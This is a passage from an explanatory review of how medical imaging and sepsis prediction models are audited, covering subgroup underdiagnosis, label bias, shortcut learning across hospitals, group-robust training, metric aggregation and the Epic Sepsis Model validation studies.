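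The groups with more underdiagnosis also had less overdiagnosis (reports of disease in healthy patients). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, because a model that was only less accurate for some groups would make more mistakes of both kinds. But the same pattern appears whenever one group's scores are shifted relative to another's, as with the beta-blocker patients in the previous section.

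Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that a difference in disease frequency could produce such a shift. In CheXpert, depending on race, 14% to 21% of women under 40 had "no finding", compared with 7% to 9% of women over 40. A model that learns that young patients are more often healthy will tend to give them higher "no finding" scores, whether or not they are ill. If the same threshold is used for everyone, the model will then wrongly clear more of the ill young patients and wrongly flag fewer of the healthy ones. Seyyed-Kalantari's group also reported that, among patients the models had cleared, young people were less likely to be ill than older people, a related effect of disease frequency.

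Bernhardt's group distinguish differences in disease frequency or the mix of patients from a second possible cause, in which doctors have missed disease more often in some groups and the labels contain their mistakes. Developers can address the first cause by reweighting the training data or adjusting the thresholds. If the labels are wrong, which is the annotation shift described earlier, experts may have to label the images again.

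Wrong labels also undermine the audit, because Seyyed-Kalantari's group had split each dataset at random into training and test cases, so both contained the same kinds of labelling errors. Suppose 100 patients in a group are ill, but doctors missed the disease in 20 of them, so those 20 carry the label "no finding". In the audit, a model that detects the disease in all 100 will appear to make 20 mistakes, while a model that has learned the doctors' bias and misses the same 20 will appear to make none.

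In this example, though, the better model appears to overdiagnose the neglected group, because it reports disease in people mislabeled as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues instead found underdiagnosis in under-served patients. Testing a fair model against such labels would not by itself explain their result. Differences in disease frequency could explain it, as could a model that had learned to treat disease in some groups as normal.

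Everyone in the dispute accepts that the labels are imperfect. Software extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that nobody had tested how well it worked for each patient group. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists' own labels in which the software scored only 0.76 for "no finding" on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV.

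Bernhardt's group list separate thresholds for each patient group among the possible corrections. Seyyed-Kalantari's group object that a threshold for a small group would be very uncertain, that the number of thresholds multiplies with each added characteristic, and that people do not always report their race consistently. Making both error rates equal may also require deliberately making the model worse for one group. These objections are more persuasive for combinations of race, sex and insurance than for age, which hospitals record reliably and which divides patients into large groups.

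Later audits have found similar gaps in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested models that learn from images and text together. Their underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more underdiagnosis again tended to have less overdiagnosis, which raises the same question about disease frequency.

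Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, raised confounding as another problem with the 2021 audit. A confounder is a factor linked to both group membership and the result. For example, a gap between two racial groups might reflect a difference in age. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, tried to account for confounders. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk that the model would miss an abnormality, even after adjustment for race, age and breast density. Neither race nor density was significantly linked to misses, so a developer who looked only at race would have overlooked the feature most worth working on.

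### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Label bias can also arise when the recorded outcome is accurate but measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient would need.

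The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. At that level, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

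An audit that checked the score only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, black patients went on to incur costs of $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The score was roughly calibrated in both groups for cost, which it was built to predict, and the software did not use race as an input. But black patients incurred $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. Correct predictions of cost therefore understated their needs. The researchers could see this only because they also had other outcomes, including diagnoses and laboratory results.

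To estimate the size of the effect, they simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. These results give a better estimate of what a developer could achieve by changing the label than the simulation's 46.5% does, because the simulation used patients' actual health,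 which isn't available when a model makes its predictions.

Obermeyer's group could also see whom doctors enrolled, which is rare in an audit. Doctors received the scores of patients above the 55th percentile and could consider them for the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the bias.

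According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the finding in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted costs with predicted health and reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

### Finding subgroups without metadata

Hospitals often lack metadata, the recorded information about a patient or scan that auditors use to form groups. In recent work, researchers have developed the clustering idea of 2019 so that software can propose the groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested a method called DOMINO on chest X-rays and skin lesions, and their 2026 paper extends the X-ray work. The method has four steps:

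1. A separate image model, CLIP, converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. CLIP learned from ordinary pictures and captions, not from medical scans.
2. The software adds the prediction that the medical model made for that image.
3. It sorts the images into groups (15 in these studies) whose members resemble each other in appearance and in prediction.
4. The researchers measure the medical model's performance in each group against the known outcomes.

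In the third step, the software fits a statistical model in which the probability that an image belongs to group *j* is proportional to

P(j) × P(appearance | j) × P(prediction | j)^γ

P(j) is the group's share of all images. The other two terms measure how typical the image's appearance and prediction are of that group. A larger γ gives the prediction more influence, and the researchers set it to 10 for the chest X-rays and 50 for the skin lesions. The original version of DOMINO also used the true diagnosis to form groups. Bissoto's team removed it, so a hospital can form the groups before it knows the outcomes, although it still needs outcomes to measure performance.

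Nobody has a list of the real hidden subgroups to check the results against, so the researchers first created their own by adding two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines. They put each mark more often on images with disease, and a model trained on these images learned to use both as shortcuts. The software was given no information about either mark, but it separated the images with one mark, the other, both and neither, and the accuracy in its groups matched the true pattern. An audit that checked for only one mark missed the largest gaps. The test was fairly easy because the marks were designed to have a strong effect on the model.

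On real X-rays, performance varied much more across the software's 15 groups than across the conventional audit's groups, which were based on metadata. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the software's groups, compared with 80% to 94% across the metadata groups. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%, compared with 39% to 60%.

Part of this difference comes from the method, which uses the medical model's own predictions to help form the groups. The group with the lowest accuracy consisted almost entirely of X-rays that the model had called positive, so the model's sensitivity in that group was bound to be near 100% and its specificity near zero. Its accuracy of 61% was roughly the PPV of those calls. Similarly, the software found a group of 738 skin lesions in which the model was only 5% accurate. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so at least 680 of the mistakes were false alarms.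 The group is useful for finding out what triggers false alarms, but it contains at most 17 missed cancers.

In another group, which included many patients with pacemakers, the model's accuracy was 76%, which suggested that it was using the pacemaker as a shortcut. In a group with many heavy men, the model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients like these to a doctor for assessment. But in the conventional audit, the model's sensitivity for patients with a body mass index over 40 was 47%, the same as for all patients, so a rule based only on weight would probably not identify the patients whom the model misses.

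The researchers could not explain every group. Two groups had similar recorded features, but the model's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other. The groups also depended on which image model described the X-rays. None of the 15 groups found with CLIP had a link to lung disease, but four found with BiomedCLIP, which learned from medical images and text, did. With BiomedCLIP, the software also found a group of older patients in whom the model's sensitivity was 17%.

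The groups the software discovered generally did not follow sex, age or ethnicity, so it would not have replaced the conventional audit, which showed that the model found more enlarged hearts and raised more false alarms in black patients. A hospital would need both audits to detect gaps between demographic groups as well as gaps between the groups the software discovers.

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPRA, a system that estimates missing metadata, such as age band, sex or image quality, from the image itself. The developers use a small set of patients with recorded metadata to correct the estimates and measure how reliable each one is. CAPRA then groups patients by the estimates and gives more weight to features that it can estimate well and that have large performance gaps. Clinicians can understand a group such as "poor image quality" more easily than an unnamed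 cluster. But CAPRA, like schema completion, can find gaps only in the features its developers chose.

### Training for the worst group

Once developers know which group does badly, they can train the model to give that group more weight. Ordinary training reduces the average error over all cases, so a group with 5% of the cases has 5% of the influence. Group-robust training reduces the error of the worst group instead. The standard method, GroupDRO, works as follows:

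1. The developers assign each training case to a group.
2. The software measures the model's average error, or loss, in each group.
3. It increases the weight of the groups with the highest loss.
4. It adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times, and the developers keep the version that does best on the worst group in a separate set of cases.

An invented example shows why average performance can suffer under GroupDRO. A common group has 95% of the cases and a loss of 0.10, and a rare group has 5% of the cases and a loss of 0.80, so the average loss is 0.135. A change to the model would reduce the rare group's loss to 0.50 but raise the common group's to 0.15. Ordinary training would not make this change, because the average loss would rise to about 0.168. GroupDRO would make it, because the worst group's loss would fall.

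Other methods need less information about groups. JTT trains one model, then trains a second that gives more weight to the cases the first got wrong. DFR trains a model in the ordinary way, then retrains only its last layer on data in which the groups are balanced.

Li's group tested what happened when these methods used CAPRA's groups. The task in this table was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and "average" means balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity:

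| Method | Average without CAPRA | Average with CAPRA | Worst group without CAPRA | Worst group with CAPRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 65.6% | 82.5% | 48.1% | 61.4% |
| JTT | 81.0% | 78.6% | 61.5% | 66.9% |
| DFR | 89.5% | 81.0% | 77.7% | 74.5% |

JTT made the expected trade-off, gaining 5.4 points in the worst group and losing 2.4 points on average. DFR got worse on both measures, while GroupDRO improved on both, although its starting results were poor. Two other methods also improved slightly on both. Average accuracy therefore often falls, but not always, and a fall does not guarantee that the worst group will benefit. The figures compare robust methods with each other, so they do not show what a developer would lose by giving up ordinary training.

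Bissoto's group retrained their model with GroupDRO to reduce its reliance on pacemakers, treating the cluster with many pacemakers as one group. Balanced accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on X-rays that people had separately labeled for pacemakers. Only 200 test images had these labels, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Group-robust training also relies on the recorded labels. If a model performs badly on a group because the group's labels are wrong, as with degenerative joint disease in the limb X-rays, giving that group extra weight pushes the model further towards the wrong answers. Developers therefore need to check the group's labels before they retrain the model.

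### Small groups and absent clinicians

Real audits can also produce wide confidence intervals, like those in the earlier cancer example. The model found about 34 of the 38 subtle fractures in the hip-fracture test, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity on these fractures runs from 76% to 96%. Since its overall sensitivity was 98%, the model probably does worse on subtle fractures, but it might miss anywhere from one in 25 to one in four of them. A hospital might accept the model at the lower miss rate but not at the higher one.

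Comparing two groups requires even more patients. Suppose a model finds 45 of 50 cancers in one group and 40 of 50 in another. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24, so the audit can neither establish a gap nor rule out a large one. To estimate the difference to within 5 points, the auditors would need about 385 patients with cancer in each group. If the smaller group accounts for 5% of cancers, the whole test set would need about 7,700 cancers. In a screening programme where 1% of people have cancer, the test set would have to include about 770,000 people.

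Auditors who examine many groups will also find some gaps by chance. With 20 comparisons and the usual 5% significance threshold, they should expect about one false discovery even if the model performs equally well in every group. Bissoto and colleagues used a stricter threshold to allow for this, but doing so makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals for each subgroup. Readers can then distinguish a group in which the model does well from one with too few patients to tell.

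Like other tests on stored records, most audits don't measure how clinicians respond to the software's output. If the software misses a hip fracture, an audit counts one error whether the doctor ordered another scan because the patient could not stand or trusted the software and sent the patient home.

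## Tests in other hospitals and in later years

When researchers split one hospital's records at random into training and test cases, both sets come from the same scanners, staff and labelling rules. A feature that identifies the hospital or one of its departments can then help the model as much in the test as in training. A test on patients from another hospital or a later period may show that the feature was a shortcut.

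### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. The researchers trained three models and tested them on patients they had not used in training. These are the AUROCs:

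| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. AUROC compares ill patients with healthy ones in pairs, and nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test match an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. A model can rank these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. The researchers calculated that a score based only on each hospital's pneumonia rate, without the image, would reach 0.861.

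A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It used the metal markers that technicians place on the patient to show left and right. Cropping out the markers would not have prevented this, because in a typical NIH image about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

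To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was always 5%, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
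| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on new patients from the same two hospitals, but it did no better on patients from Indiana. It is less certain whether its performance there fell, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest Indiana result runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

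AUROC also understates how badly a model can perform at another hospital. The Mount Sinai model's AUROC fell moderately at the NIH, from 0.802 to 0.717, but its predicted risks there were almost meaningless. The calibration slope, which is 1 when observed risk rises in step with predicted risk, was 0.047. The NIH model's slope at Mount Sinai was 10.4.

Shortcuts can exist inside a single hospital too. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could raise a patient's score because of which machine took the X-ray.

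A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and tested them on images from another source. Their first dataset combined 408 images, mostly of COVID-19 patients and many cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 older NIH images. The second drew both positive and negative images from one region of Spain. Models trained on either dataset had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other.

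DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better at the new site. The drop also persisted when they counted images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs could not fully explain it.

They then replaced the left-right marker on a COVID-19 image with one from a negative image, and the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Even with the new marker, the model still classified the image as positive because its original prediction had been so extreme. Other tests suggested that the models had learned some real signs of COVID-19 in the lungs as well as the shortcuts.

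These models probably harmed few patients. Imaging Technology News quotes DeGrave as saying that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

### The best model on average can be the worst for a subset

A hospital choosing between several models will naturally prefer the one with the best published accuracy. Researchers have often found that models which do better on the original data also do better on new data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether the pattern holds for every part of the new data. The work comes from Marzyeh Ghassemi's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their test on chest X-rays had four steps:

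1. They trained 1,800 models on four public collections to say whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and measured each model's accuracy on new images from those collections.
2. They ran the models on 71,433 images from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR, and recorded which models classified each image correctly.
3. For a chosen number of images, software searched for the subset on which accuracy had the most negative correlation with accuracy on the original collections. A correlation of −1 would mean that the accuracies formed a perfect downward line, with the best original model doing worst.
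4. The software searched with 60% of the models and used another 20% to choose between search settings. The researchers calculated the final correlation on the remaining 20%.

These are some of the results, with randomly chosen subsets for comparison:

| Images in subset | Share of MIMIC-CXR images | Correlation in selected subset | Correlation in random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7% | −0.98 | 0.86 |
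| 30,000 | 42% | −0.99 | 0.85 |
| 45,000 | 63% | −0.91 | 0.85 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| 71,433 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Over all the images, models that did better at the original sites also did better at the new one. But the software could find tens of thousands of images on which the models' ranking was almost completely reversed.

In the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Ghassemi says that the model that performs best on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 75% comes from the 55,000 X-rays, which are actually 77% of the total. The 6% comes from a test on drawings of objects such as dogs and guitars. In the study's other medical task, finding tumours in slides of lymph nodes, the figures were 27% at one hospital and 41% at another.

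Ghassemi's statement is stronger than the criterion behind the percentages. Salaudeen and colleagues took the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, and at a correlation of −0.46, the model that did best originally may not be the worst on the subset. The statement is closer to literally true for the 45,000-image subset, where the correlation between the models' ranks was −0.93. Even there, the correlation doesn't show how many more mistakes the originally better models made.

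Some other results depend on a few unusual models. For the drawings and for the slides from the hospital with the 41% figure, the correlation between ranks was positive (0.35 and 0.28), even though the ordinary correlation was negative. The 6% figure is therefore weak evidence of a reversed ranking.

The search itself can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose model A classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly and model B classifies 800 correctly. Both are right on 730, only A is right on 120, only B is right on 70, and both are wrong on 80. If someone removes the 120 images that only A got right, B beats A by 91% to 83% on the remaining 880. A is then less accurate than B on a subset containing 88% of the data, although it did worse than B on only 70 of those images and the same as B on the other 810.

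Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by recalculating the result on models not used in the search. Most of these models showed the same reversal, which they would not have done if A and B had differed only by chance. The researchers reached the same conclusion when the two sets of models had different architectures, although the correlations changed in strength. The reversal therefore reflects something that models trained on these data have in common.

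However, the search used the correct label of every image and the record of which models had got it right, so the images were not held out. Large subsets could also contain many images like the 810 in the example, which add to the percentage without contributing to the reversal. The 75% figure is therefore the most the search could find in this collection, not an estimate of the share of patients at another hospital for whom the best model would be a bad choice. A stronger test would be to train software to recognise such images without their labels, then check whether the ranking reversed in new patients.

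Wrong labels could explain some of the reversal, because they can make a better model look worse, as in the underdiagnosis audit. The researchers compared their subsets with the images that models most often got wrong, and argue that the weak correlations among those images are evidence against general difficulty or random label errors as the cause. But the correlation was −0.44 among the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays, so the X-ray results don't rule out label errors as a partial cause.

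The affected patients are also hard to identify. The paper reports that a category of disease in the lining of the lungs was more common in the 55,000-image subset (68%) than overall (61%). That difference is too small to help a doctor recognise patients the model may fail. Before choosing a model, a hospital can still compare the candidates within groups it can identify, such as patients with and without a chest drain.

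### Fairness corrections at a new hospital

Corrections that close a gap between patient groups at one hospital may not close it at another. Networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have not been able to identify, so a model may use race, as well as age or sex, as a shortcut for predicting disease. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023, final version 2024), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, examined such shortcuts in X-rays and in images of skin and eyes.

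The researchers found that correcting the shortcuts reduced the gaps between groups on data like the training data. But the models that best balanced accuracy and fairness on that data were not reliably the best on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less information about patients' demographics often had smaller gaps at new sites. A developer who cannot test at every future hospital could therefore use the amount of demographic information a model encodes as one guide when choosing between models, although this tendency does not guarantee that a given model will perform equally well for all groups.

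The earlier sepsis example shows how a correction can fail. At the first hospital, beta-blockers lowered scores by 10 points, and thresholds of 40 for patients on the drugs and 50 for everyone else gave equal error rates. Suppose doctors at a second hospital prescribe lower doses, and the difference in scores there is only 5 points. With the same two thresholds, the error rates are:

| | No beta-blocker | Beta-blocker |
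|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 16% | 7% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 16% | 31% |

The correction has created a gap in the opposite direction. The second hospital would have to audit the model on its own patients to detect this, and a small hospital may have too few patients for a precise comparison.

### Change over time

A model can also begin to fail at the hospital where it was built. At Mount Sinai, for example, a model might have learned to give higher pneumonia scores to images from the ward machines. If the hospital later bought the same machines for its emergency department, scores there would rise even though the patients had not changed.

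Coding can similarly affect the recorded outcome. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than those used for the other two sources. A hospital that changed from a strict rule to a loose one would immediately record more pneumonia, and a well-calibrated model would appear to underestimate risk. New treatments can change the outcomes themselves, and so can a change in case mix, for example when a new specialist unit attracts sicker patients.

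The period when an image was taken can also become a shortcut. In the second COVID-19 dataset, the positive and negative images came from the same region but from different periods. DeGrave and colleagues had expected this dataset to contain fewer shortcuts than the first, but the models trained on it also did badly elsewhere.

Hospitals can look for drift, meaning distribution shift that develops over time, in the inputs or in the model's results. One way to check the inputs is to train a second model to tell recent images from older ones. If it succeeds, the images have changed in some way. The network that identified hospitals in the pneumonia study works in the same way, and it recognised 96% of the Indiana images and almost all the Mount Sinai ones. But the NIH model's AUROC was clearly lower at Mount Sinai than at the NIH (0.695 against 0.750), while in Indiana it was 0.725, a difference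 small enough to be due to chance. A detector of this kind would have raised an alarm in both places without showing where the model was doing worse, which is the method's main weakness.

Checking results against known diagnoses measures the harm directly, but it is slow. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at a hospital with ten cases of the disease a month. The hospital needs about 70 cases, or seven months of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If sensitivity falls only in a subgroup with 5% of the cases, collecting 70 cases from that subgroup takes nearly 12 years. Monitoring the model's inputs can give an earlier warning, and staff can then check a sample of the affected images by hand.

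### Models that alter their own data

Once clinicians act on a model's output, they change the outcomes that the hospital will later use to judge it. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. If it ran silently, its sensitivity would be 80% and its PPV 53%. Now suppose staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations:

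| | Silent model | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Measured PPV | 53% | 27% |

The model has prevented 40 deteriorations, but its measured performance is worse. It would have been even worse if the treatment had worked better. A manager who saw only the performance figures might switch off a useful system.

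Retraining on the new data can do more damage. The new model would learn that patients like the 150 have a 27% risk of deteriorating, because the records show their outcomes after treatment. If the hospital raises alerts at a risk of 30%, these patients would no longer trigger one. Unless staff treated them anyway, their real risk would return to 53%.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have lung cancer and a model flags 100 patients, including 12 of the 20. Doctors scan everyone flagged and find all 12 cancers. Of the other eight, they find only four during the follow-up period. The records contain 16 cancers, so the model appears to have found 75% of cancers, when it found 60% of the actual 20. If developers retrain the model on these records, the four undiagnosed patients will be labeled as cancer-free.

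A hospital could avoid both errors by withholding the alerts for a random group of patients and giving everyone in the study the same diagnostic tests. But withholding alerts that staff believe are useful may be hard to justify. Less directly, the hospital could record who received treatment because of an alert and estimate what would have happened to them without it. The quality of that estimate depends on how well the records show why doctors treated some patients and not others.

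### What external validation can miss

External validation can reveal shortcuts that work only at the training hospital, and it can measure calibration on local patients. It is less useful for finding shortcuts that also work elsewhere. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that identifies collapsed lungs by relying on chest drains may do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated cases in an emergency department. DeGrave and colleagues similarly point out that if one sex is more often infected at both the training hospital and the new one, a model that recognises sex from an X-ray will keep part of its accuracy without detecting any disease.

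A good or bad result at a new hospital may also reflect how researchers built the test. A model trained on poor labels could score higher elsewhere if doctors there had chosen clear examples of illness and health. Small tests can miss a real decline. The Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the confidence interval for the NIH model's AUROC there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so its true value could have been about 0.1 lower than at the NIH, or slightly higher.

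The X-ray studies in this section all tested systems on stored images, so they could not show a feedback loop or a doctor correcting a mistake. Stored records can also be more complete than they were at the time of the decision, because staff have since added late results and corrected errors. Zech and colleagues therefore call for prospective tests at a variety of hospitals, in which researchers follow new patients and measure how the system affects diagnosis in real use.

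## Sepsis alerts measured by patient, by hour and by hospital

The X-ray models in the previous section produced one result per image. A sepsis model produces a new score every few minutes throughout a patient's hospital stay, so evaluators have to decide which scores to count. On one set of patients, version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.47, depending on that decision.

### Version 1 and late predictions

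Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

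Of the 843 septic patients the model caught, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. The other 183 did not, so they had the most to gain from an alert. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. It also said their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. But the hospital had adopted the low threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed even more cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

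Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also pointed to the 183 patients, saying its model would probably have identified them when staff might otherwise have missed them. Both sides therefore accept the number but disagree about whether finding these patients justifies the extra work.

The gap between Epic's AUROC and Michigan's comes mostly from how each defined sepsis and dated its onset. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, explains the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores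 produced after a clinician had acted.

Late scores are a particular problem because version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, an alert fires at 10:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. An evaluator who compares only the alert with the formal criteria will credit the model with 40 minutes' warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. This is called label leakage, because the model's input already contained information about the outcome it was meant to predict.

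Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They treated four kinds of order as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, which rises in severe sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria. The model's results depended heavily on which scores the researchers counted:

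| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Part of the fall probably comes from the method, because the researchers represented each stay by its highest score in the period they counted. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after 5 hours, while patients without it typically stayed 86 hours and so had much longer to reach a high score. Early scores also draw on fewer test results. The 0.47 therefore doesn't prove that the early scores contained no information, but it does suggest that much of the 0.87 came from scores the model produced after clinicians had recognised the illness.

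Version 1's accuracy also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the two Michigan studies with a study of nine other hospitals and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. Across those nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest values came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at 12% of stays. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill.

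### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses many decision trees instead of the original formula, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ failure. The company says this definition did not exist when it developed version 1 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review).

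The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 emergency visits and admissions at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. For each system, the researchers chose the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold | AUROC | Specificity | PPV | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
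| Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.7% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 2.2% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital cannot safely copy another's. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. A lower sepsis rate also didn't always mean a lower PPV. MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis rate but a higher PPV than Michigan, because the model raised far fewer false alerts there.

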